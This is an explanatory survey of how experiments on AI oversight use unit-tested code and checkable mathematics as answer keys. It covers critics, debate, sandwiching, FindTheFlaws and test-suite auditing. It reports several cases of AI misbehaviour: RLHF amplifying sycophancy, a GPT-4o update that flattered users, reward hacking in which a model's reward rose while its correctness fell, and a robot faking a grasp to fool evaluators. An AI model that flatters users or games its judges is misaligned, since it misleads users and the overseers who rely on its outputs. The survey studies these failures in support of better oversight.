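# Unit-Tested Code and Checkable Mathematics as Ground Truth for Experiments on AI Oversight

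## Why experiments on oversight need an answer key

An oversight experiment measures how well a human or machine judge can tell which of an AI model's answers are right. Usually some judges work alone while others get help, such as a written critique of the answer or a debate between two models, and the experimenter compares their verdicts. To score the verdicts, the experimenter needs an answer key, which is a record of which answers are right that doesn't come from the judges. Many experimenters get one by having the model write code, which they can run against tests, or solve mathematics problems whose final answers they already have.

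The quality of judging matters because developers train AI models on judgments.

### How a judge's mistakes become trained behaviour

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, people compare pairs of answers and record which is better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on these records, which are called preference labels. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

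The reward model turns comparisons into numbers. It gives every answer a score r, and the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises that to about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include correctness. If judges regularly prefer a fluent but incorrect answer to a clumsy but correct one, the scores that best fit their labels will rank the incorrect answer higher, and the last step of training will then make fluent errors more common.

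OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case that was easy to see on film. A robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's comparisons of video clips, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the object so that it seemed to be grasping it from the camera's angle.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes one such fault, sycophancy, more common. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief, and compare the sycophantic answers a model gives before RLHF with its other answers. Under light training pressure, sycophancy grows if the sycophantic answers have the higher average reward. As the pressure increases, the highest rewards in each group matter more, so a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can make sycophancy grow even if the sycophantic answers have the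 lower average. The bias comes from the people who supplied the labels. If they favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will give such answers higher rewards.

Something like this happened in public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, the company's evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

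An answer key makes the same process measurable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, and its verdicts served directly as the reward, with no reward model in between. When the judge worked without help, the reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers peaked and then fell. The researchers could detect this fall, which the reward curve did not show, because they had a reference answer for every problem. In this training, they used those answers only for measurement.

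### Assistance, confidence and agreement

Assistance is anything an experimenter gives the judge to try to improve its verdict. One form is a critic, a model that reads an answer and describes its apparent errors. CriticGPT, for example, is an OpenAI critic that reviews code. Another form is debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of the judge. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

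Early results with critics were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looking for flaws in summaries reported about 50% more of them when they could read a model's critiques. But people who report more flaws don't necessarily judge summaries more accurately, since a critic can also invent problems.

Judges' confidence is a bad guide to their accuracy, so asking whether the help made them surer cannot replace an answer key. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of a set of hard questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When they then read the AI's explanation too, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve further. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), the experimenters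 secretly replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy dropped to around 20% on questions where participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, while their self-reported confidence stayed roughly the same.

Agreement between judges has a different weakness, since judges can make the same mistake. If they all overlook a bug, they agree perfectly despite being wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge, from several vendors, and found that they agreed with one another more than with the reference labels and tended to make mistakes on the same items. A second opinion from such a judge therefore adds less than it seems to.

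### The sandwiching design

The case that worries researchers most is a model that knows more than anyone who supervises it, because then nobody has an answer key. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to simulate that situation while an answer key still exists. The experimenter picks a task on which the model's ability is sandwiched between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts measure how well the participants did.

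*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a small experiment, with two simplifications. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing question sets with known answers replaced the experts. One set was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The other was QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

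| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who could question an unreliable model thus did better than people or the model did alone. Their average confidence on MMLU also rose, from 54% to 80%. But when the participants' pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% of the MMLU answers were correct, and some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible. The experiment was small, with results from four people per task after the researchers set aside one unusually strong performer in each group. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, and people supervising a stronger model would not have those answers.

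*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. People without software expertise ask a model to specify a program for them, and an expert evaluator assesses the resulting document.

### Where the key comes from

Experts can supply an answer key for almost any subject, but it takes effort. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked the facts in AI-written text. It had them rate single sentences because good reference labels were harder to collect for whole responses. The labels made it possible to see that raters relied too much on the AI when shown its verdict and confidence, and that showing them only search results and quoted evidence avoided the problem.

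When experts are too expensive, experimenters are tempted to have models supply the reference answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges doing this in one of its benchmarks, though it otherwise argues against the practice. Human reviewers supplied the reference scores for 15 of the benchmark's 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on human scores supplied the other 39. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), a study of sorting short texts into categories, keeps only items on which three models all agree, and describes the resulting labels as a "high-consensus reference" and not as objective truth. AI judges often share errors, so an answer key made this way will overrate any judge that makes the same mistakes as the models behind it.

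Experimenters can also plant errors. Besides ordinary summaries, Saunders and colleagues used summaries that people had written to be misleading, and judges with critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often than judges without them. The experimenter knows that the planted flaw is there, but the rest of the answer remains unchecked. A flaw that a person invents may also be easier or harder to spot than one that a model makes by accident.

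The remaining source is an automatic check. For code, this is usually built from unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a collection of these tests is a test suite. The equivalent in mathematics is a final-answer check, which compares the final answer in a solution with a reference answer. We use "checker" for both kinds of check and for software that verifies a formal proof line by line. A checker labels each answer right or wrong, and these labels make up the answer key.

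Code and mathematics became the usual choice largely for practical reasons. Once the tests or reference answers exist, a computer can label thousands of answers with little effort, and another laboratory can run the same checker and expect the same labels. More important for an oversight experiment, the labels do not depend on the judge. A persuasive explanation can change a judge's mind about a program but not the program's output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses code and logic puzzles for this reason, to check the judge's verdicts against the truth. The tests can still be biased, because a person or a model has to write them. But Shapira and colleagues point out that if a unit test rewards the wrong thing, the fault lies in the specification, whereas a skewed reward model reflects the biases of the people who labelled its data.

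It is odd to study judges on tasks that don't need one, and Kenton and colleagues concede that anyone who had correct labels would simply train on them. They therefore withhold the labels from the judge, which puts it in the same position as a judge of, say, open-ended research, while the experimenter can still check its accuracy. *AutoRefine* (2026), which used 417 attempts by an AI agent at changes to a company's code, likewise removed the tests from everything the AI judges read. This also had a practical aim, because only some code changes come with tests, and a judge that proves accurate on those can then score similar changes that have none.

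### Mistakes of the checker and mistakes of the judge

Checkers err too, and the two ways in which they do so mirror the two ways in which judges err.

| | Passes a wrong answer | Fails a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | missed error | unfair failure |
| Judge | false acceptance | false rejection |

Tests usually miss an error because they are incomplete. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) notes that a benchmark's label "is only as good as its tests". A solution fails unfairly when a test requires something the task didn't specify.

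Experimenters count the judge's false acceptances and false rejections separately because assistance can reduce one while increasing the other. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measures both for this reason. The two mistakes also harm training differently. Elasky and colleagues observe that a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

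### One experiment in miniature

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers, taking the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. A model submits this program:

```
def median(numbers):
    numbers = sorted(numbers)
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The first judge sees only the task and the program. The program sorts the list and picks the middle entry, which looks right, so the judge accepts it. A second judge of similar skill also gets a critic's objection that the program returns 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2, although the median is 2.5. The second judge works through the example, finds that the critic is right and rejects the program.

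Neither judge has seen the test suite, which has three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, the list 7 should give 7, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. The program passes the first two tests and fails the third, so the answer key labels it incorrect. The first judge therefore made a false acceptance, and the second judged correctly.

One program is little evidence, because a critic that complained about everything would have done equally well on it. The experimenter therefore needs to include correct programs too. Suppose a repaired version correctly averages the two middle values, but the critic objects that it crashes on an empty list. The task rules out empty lists, so the program is correct, but a judge who trusts the critic will reject it. Over a few hundred programs, the experimenter can compare how often judges accept buggy programs and how often they reject correct ones,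 with and without critiques.

All of this depends on the third test. Without it, the original program passes, and the answer key wrongly lists it as correct. The judge who overlooked the bug is then scored as correct, the judge who caught it is marked wrong for rejecting the program, and the critique appears to have done harm. A badly chosen extra test can distort the score in the critic's favour. If the suite requires a particular result for the empty list, the repaired program fails unfairly, and the judge who accepted the critic's baseless objection is scored as correct.

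## Choosing the tasks, the answers to be judged and the comparison groups

The critic in the median example was useful because the first judge had overlooked the bug. If the bug had been obvious to every judge, the experiment could not have shown whether the critic helped. The experimenter therefore has to choose problems of suitable difficulty, the answers to show, and the groups to compare before recruiting judges.

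### How hard the problems should be

Assistance can improve verdicts only where unaided judges make mistakes. Suppose a critique prevents one in three of those mistakes. Judges who were right 65% of the time would then be right about 77% of the time, while judges who were right 95% of the time would reach less than 97%. The experimenter needs roughly 235 independent verdicts per group in the first case and 2,250 in the second to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

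Problems can also be too hard. A judge who cannot follow a program cannot check a critique of it, and has to guess whether to trust the critic. Selecting hard questions can also raise the share of wrong labels. A common method is to keep the questions where a strong model's answer disagrees with the answer key, but some of these are questions where the key is wrong. If the key to 100 questions contains three mistakes, and the model answers those three correctly but gets ten others wrong, the experimenter keeps 13 questions and the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 23%.

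For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the published key. Two clinicians then answered each question, and on 97 of them neither agreed with the key. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they set those questions aside.

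Many older benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them. Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks with a single checkable answer, but most of the benchmarks they surveyed were saturated or noisily labelled, so they used the hardest that remained. For code they used CodeContests+, which adds model-written tests to an existing set of competition problems. These tests accept more of the correct programs and fewer of the incorrect ones than the original tests did. For logic they used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A solution counts as right only if it matches a hidden grid exactly, so the check is reliable however hard the puzzle is.

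They paired each answering model with a weaker model as judge, and measured what share of the problems each solved alone:

| Task | Answering model | Solved | Judge | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% |
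| Logic | Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% |

Every answering model failed on at least a quarter of the problems, so the judges had plenty of errors to catch. But failure rates go out of date quickly, and an experimenter has to measure them again for each new model.

Memorisation is harder to notice than saturation. If a problem and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may recall the solution instead of working it out. An answering model then makes few mistakes. A judge or critic can compare the answer with the solution it remembers, so its accuracy will not carry over to new problems. APPS, a 2021 collection of 10,000 programming problems from public coding sites, has tests and a wide range of difficulty, but its problems have been on the web for years. CodeContests+ still carries this risk because it adds new tests to old problems.

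One remedy is to generate new problems. Part of *FindTheFlaws* uses random sentences in Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar strict enough for software to parse. A program generated each sentence, a parser confirmed that it was grammatical, and a scrambled copy served as the wrong option. Another remedy is to use patches, which are changes to an existing body of code, from repositories that have never been public. Patches also resemble the work of today's AI agents more closely than competition problems do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CriticGPT, lists among its limitations that the programs were short and never spanned several files. However, judging a patch requires understanding much more surrounding code, and the project's tests may not cover what the patch changes.

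### Natural and inserted errors

An experimenter can use natural errors from a model's own failed attempts instead of planting them. McAleese and colleagues used both natural and inserted bugs. The natural bugs were typically easier for people to spot than the inserted ones, since a person had already caught each of them once. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, but differed from the mistakes that models ordinarily make.

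A test suite can avoid part of this trade-off because it can expose natural bugs that no person has noticed. But a failed test does not explain what is wrong with the program, whereas someone who inserts a bug can record what it is and where. Natural errors are therefore better for estimating how well judges would do on a model's real output, and inserted errors are better for checking whether a judge found the actual fault. Inserted errors also need to be checked for traces of the edit that could give them away. McAleese and colleagues trained models to distinguish edited programs from unedited ones, and the small models struggled.

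### Single answers, pairs and the share of wrong answers

The experimenter can show the judge one answer and ask whether it is right, or show a right and a wrong answer and ask which is better. Pairs resemble the comparisons people make when they supply preference labels, and they are easier to score because a judge who guesses is right half the time. But a judge who knows that exactly one answer is right can accept one answer by finding a flaw in the other. This method is unreliable in ordinary use, where both of a model's answers may be wrong.

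When judges assess single answers, their accuracy depends heavily on the share of answers that are wrong. If 75% are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 75% without reading them. On the medical questions that Recchia and colleagues kept, only 62 of 222 answers were right, so a judge who accepted everything would score 28%. Llama 3.3 70B accepted all the right answers and about three quarters of the wrong ones, and scored 45%.

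Judges' beliefs about this share can also change their verdicts. Partway through the medical work, the researchers began telling the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and with the answer key 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%. The other clinicians' answers did not change significantly. The questions before and after the announcement were different, which may explain some of the change, but the result is reason enough to give every group the same information about the error rate.

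### What repeated sampling changes

A strong model makes few mistakes, so an experimenter who wants pairs may have it attempt each problem many times, then keep one answer that passes the tests and one that fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 98% of the time, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing a usable pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Half of the answers in the finished set are therefore wrong, although a user would rarely see such mistakes. The experiment then measures whether judges can tell the model's rare errors from its usual answers. It also excludes every problem that the model always gets wrong, and these consistent errors may be the ones that most need a judge's attention.

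On very hard problems, repeated sampling can also introduce errors into the answer key. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, and 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests. About two thirds of the passing programs are then wrong. The more attempts it takes to get a passing program, the more closely the experimenter should examine that program.

Some experimenters select answers that have already fooled a judge or a critic. For example, McAleese and colleagues asked the people inserting bugs to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This yields subtle errors, but it makes the judge or critic used for selection look worse than it is. Suppose a judge errs at random on 30% of all answers, and the experimenter keeps only the answers it got wrong. Its recorded accuracy on those answers is zero, but if it judges them again without help, its accuracy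 will rise to 70%. Unaided judges therefore have to assess the selected answers again, or the experimenter will wrongly attribute this rise to the assistance.

### FindTheFlaws

When answers are labelled only right or wrong, a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full credit. *FindTheFlaws* is designed to reveal such cases. Its five datasets contain long answers that experts have either confirmed as sound or annotated with their flaws. The item counts below come from the later conference version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) and exclude items that the researchers marked as unreliable.

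| Dataset | What the judge reads | Origin of the errors | What the annotations contain | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted them and the researchers revised them | The faulty step and an explanation | 190 |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | Natural | Two clinicians' critiques | 222 |
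| GPQA Diamond Plus | Step-by-step solutions to graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts refined them | The first wrong step | 382 |
| Python650 | Competition programs, with an argument for or against each | GPT-4 inserted the bugs and wrote the arguments | Verdicts on the programs and critiques of the arguments | 1,266 |
| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both the right and the wrong option | Verdicts and critiques for each sentence | 372 |

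To build Python650, the researchers started from human-written programs that solved their problems, asked GPT-4 to put a subtle bug into each, and used the original tests to confirm that the bug was real. They kept 325 buggy programs that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as faulty and added 325 correct programs for other problems. Two programmers then independently audited each program. They had to supply an input on which the program failed to reject it, or four inputs that it handled correctly to accept it. A computer science lecturer decided the 32 cases in which the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. The researchers dropped two problems because the output depended on the version of Python.

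For GPQA Diamond Plus, specialists, most of them with doctorates, were asked for errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with internet access. They rewrote or modified 165 of GPT-4's 198 deceptive drafts. For CELS, reviewers went through every sentence. A sentence counts as flawed if at least two reviewers objected to it and as correct if none did. The tests leave out sentences with only one objection. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes sentences on which experts disagree, which may be the hardest to judge.

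In Modified TheoremQA, four of the 95 corrupted solutions had significant errors in the calculation but ended in the correct answer, so a check of the final answer alone would have passed them.

The researchers asked models to say whether an answer was correct or flawed and to name any flaw, and they scored the two tasks separately. A Claude model judged whether the named flaw was the one the experts had recorded, which may favour some styles of explanation over others. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o and o3-mini were almost equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, scoring 0.69 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. But o3-mini named the recorded flaw in 62% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-4o in only 41%. GPT-4o had rejected 75% of the flawed solutions, so it named the recorded flaw in at most about 55% of those rejections.

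In a debate experiment, this second score helps explain a failure. If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, right-or-wrong labels cannot show whether the judges are struggling to follow sound arguments or the debaters have started making false ones. If the flaw in an answer has been recorded, the experimenter can check whether an objection was real.

Faulty reasoning can also support a correct verdict. For 323 of the 648 programs in Python650, the programmers found problems in GPT-4's argument for the correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues used such arguments as a separate test, and in the 2026 version the best model identified the recorded problem 40% of the time and human experts 26%. The experts' low score suggests that some of the misses come from the records, because two competent reviewers may describe different faults in the same argument. By contrast, the experts agreed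 with the key 98% of the time on whether the programs were correct. Asking judges to locate the error therefore provides more information but makes the key noisier.

Most of *FindTheFlaws* is already saturated for strong models. When asked only whether a program was right or wrong, o3 (April 2025) nearly matched the human experts. The datasets remain useful with weaker judges, since Llama 3.3 70B judged only 68% of those programs correctly. An experimenter can test whether a critique helps Llama judge answers that a stronger model could judge alone.

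### Which groups to compare

Comparing unaided with assisted judges shows whether the help made a difference, but not whether the judges contributed anything. To measure that, the experimenter also has to score the assistant's own verdicts. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and assisted judges are right 78% of the time, the help may have raised the judges' accuracy considerably, but the assistant's verdicts alone would still be more accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored their critics' own verdicts as well as those of the judges.

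Another group receives consultancy, or one-sided advocacy. Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether an opponent adds anything beyond one advocate's explanation. The result depends on who chooses the consultant's side. In many experiments the researchers assign it, and the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, so that judge scores as well as the model does. Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat and closer to ordinary use, in which people see the answer a model actually gives. In a stricter version, researchers also train the consultant to be convincing.

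Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy and let their critic agree with the answer if it found nothing wrong. They also included a group in which the judge saw only the problem and the proposed answer. Debate uses more computation than a single consultant and might win merely because a second model had worked on the problem, so they also tried a version with two independent consultants.

Everything else about the groups should match, including the time allowed, the pay and the tools. A judge who is allowed to run a program can find a bug by trying a few inputs. If only the assisted judges are allowed to do this, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the critique from the effect of running the code. The reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study could run code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes to write each review. Unaided reviewers who had five minutes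 and could not run code would have been a poor comparison group.

Time limits are hard to match because reading the assistance takes time. If both groups have ten minutes and the critique takes three to read, assisted judges have seven left for the program. An equal limit is fair if the question is whether critiques are worth a judge's time. To learn whether critiques contain useful information, the experimenter should start the clock after the judge has read them. Pay also matters because a bonus for correct verdicts may make people check more carefully, with or without help.

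### Judges who defer to the model

A person working with a model can outperform both the person and the model alone without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 65% alone. A model scores 70% both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the known questions and copies the model's answers to the others, the pair scores 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

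In general, if the person knows a share k of the answers and the model's accuracy is m, the pair beats the model by k(1 − m), which is nine points in the example. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points, and it disappears once the model's knowledge covers everything the person knows. The strategy therefore fails in the case oversight research is meant to prepare for, where the model's knowledge exceeds that of its judges.

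In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that this strategy may explain part of the gain in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. They reanalysed 399 attempts at MMLU exam questions from that experiment. Participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.60 when they ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern more clearly, with averages of 3.61 and 5.80.

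This fits the idea that people answered what they knew and gained little from cross-examining the model. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that people asked more about harder questions and got more of those wrong. Deference also doesn't explain the other half of the original result, that participants beat the model by about ten points on the QuALITY stories. The number of messages had no significant relation to accuracy there, and participants, who had no time to read the story, could hardly have known the answers beforehand.

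The researchers then ran two experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to answer from their own knowledge. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without consulting other sources, and answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and received £18.16 for taking part. Half also knew of a possible £6 bonus if a model that imitated their way of questioning became more accurate, but knowing about the bonus made no significant difference.

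The second experiment gave people more time and access to evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 per question. For each question, they stated their initial confidence, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, updated their confidence, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without other AI systems. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that a search would not find the originals. Half of the participants also received research guidelines, a GPT-4-generated list of questions to investigate to check GPT-4's answer.

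| Share of answers correct | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI help | 55% | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and the extra help | 73% | 73% |

The first experiment would have looked like a success if it had compared only people's answers before and after the conversation, since their overall accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. But copying the model's initial answer every time would have scored 75%. The two-sided arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

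In the second experiment, the guidelines did not help either. The 73% for people without AI help comes from only ten participants, who relied on web searches alone and were not randomly assigned. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports that experts reviewed the guidelines for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

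The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the guidelines than without them (72% versus 74%). For the remaining 39, the researchers added a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer and changed the instructions so that, among other things, participants started the 20-minute timer after reading the guidelines instead of before. The disadvantage disappeared, but it is unclear which change was responsible, because several conditions changed at once and the second group was smaller.

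After researching online, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One who could not resolve a legal question wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Increased confidence is not always a sign of bias, since a failed search for errors is some evidence that an answer is right, and participants' confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones. But a failed search is evidence only if it could have found the error, and with poor guidelines and unfamiliar subjects it often could not. Someone judging a program can run it on an input whose correct output they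 know, and so may depend less on what the model says.

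## Building and auditing tests that decide whether code is correct

A program that passes a test suite gives the expected output on every input in the suite, but it may still go wrong on other inputs. If it does, the answer key wrongly marks it as correct. A correct program can also fail if the expected outputs don't follow from the task as the model received it.

### Coverage and mutation testing

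Suppose the task is to return the second largest distinct number in a list that contains at least two different numbers. A model submits this program:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

The program sorts the list and takes the second entry from the end. It passes two tests, returning 2 for [1, 2, 3] and 5 for [5, 9]. But for [4, 4, 1] it returns 4 instead of 1, because it counts the 4 twice.

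Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Line coverage measures the share of lines that run, and branch coverage measures the share of decision outcomes that occur, so the tests fully cover an `if` statement only when its condition is true in one test and false in another. Both measures are at 100% here because the function has one line of work and makes no decisions. The error is a missing step, which coverage can't reveal because it measures only code that exists.

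The same thing happens in real projects. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark whose tasks come from problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch for each problem. The project developers' own fix serves as the reference patch, and the tests come from the same change. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers approved. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found that in the median Verified task, only one test separates the fixed code from the broken code, and about fifty others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

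One of these tasks concerns how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the reference patch converts it. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, because the original tests used only text passwords. A test with a text password runs the faulty line, and adding a test without a password covers both branches, but neither test shows what happens when the password is a number.

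Mutation testing measures whether a test suite detects changes to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. If the tool deletes `sorted` from the program above, the mutant passes both tests, because both lists were already in order. This shows that the suite needs a test with an unsorted list, such as 3, 1, 2.

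That test improves the suite, but the program still passes. To find the missing test, the tester should start from a correct program instead:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Here `set` removes duplicates. Deleting it produces the wrong program, which passes all three tests. The tester then looks for an input on which the two programs give different outputs, and finds 4, 4, 1.

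Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can distinguish them from it, and someone has to identify and exclude them. Even a perfect mutation score shows only that the suite catches small changes to one solution. A program that uses a different method can fail in ways that none of the mutants resemble.

### More generated inputs

The simplest way to strengthen a test suite is to add inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) did this for CodeContests, a collection of programming competition problems, because competition sites rarely publish their tests. It reports that altering existing inputs and filtering the problems reduced the estimated rate of missed errors from 62% to 4%.

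*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced these altered inputs with newly generated ones. For each problem, a language model writes a generator program that produces inputs of various sizes and kinds, including awkward cases. A second program, the validator, rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. A solution known to be correct then supplies the expected outputs. The smallest version of the dataset has an average of 25 tests per problem, and the largest has 98.

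A suite's acceptance rate is the share of right programs that pass it, and its rejection rate is the share of wrong programs that fail it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 2,000 problems, using programs already known to be right or wrong. On problems with one right output per input, the CodeContests+ tests accepted 96.0% of right programs and rejected 85.7% of wrong ones. On problems with several right outputs, they accepted 96.6% and rejected 84.0%. The original CodeContests tests rejected only 76% to 78% of wrong programs, even after the researchers had removed invalid inputs.

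CodeContests+, which Elasky and colleagues used for their answer key, therefore missed about one in every six or seven wrong programs. The share may differ for the programs in their experiment.

Generated inputs often miss the rare case that breaks a particular program. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that scored full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. After solving the main problem, it ran a loop whose length was the square of the number of cows sharing a strategy. An AI judge read the program and wrote an input in which all 200,000 cows shared one strategy, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time. Random inputs would almost never give every cow the same strategy. Official verdicts can therefore be wrong, yet researchers often treat them as correct when they evaluate other test suites.

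### Comparison with a reference solution

Comparing two programs' outputs on the same input can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right output. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example in which two programs that had passed a benchmark's tests returned 159 and 167 for the same list of seven numbers. If the problem has only one correct answer, at least one of the programs is wrong. When one program is a trusted reference solution, the tester can suspect the other.

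*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to SWE-bench. GPT-4o wrote additional tests, and the researchers ran them on the reference patch and the patches coding agents had submitted. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

One task, for example, asked for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. In the original test, both x and y had missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the remaining lists differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had missing values.

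The researchers found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. Of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests on those tasks, 170 (28%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, they found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks (16%) were wrong. Both percentages cover only the tasks with weak tests, so neither is the error rate for the whole benchmark.

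Some errors came from the software that extracts SWE-bench's test results from a text log, not from the tests themselves. It sometimes mistook a comment for a test name or lost results that ran over two lines. A corrected version exposed 64 wrongly passed patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. An audit of a test suite therefore also has to cover the software that reports its results.

Comparing code against a reference can reveal an error only on the inputs tested, and any mistake in the reference carries over to the results. The comparison can also flag differences that the task allows, so a person still has to review the disagreements.

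### Tests aimed at plausible wrong programs

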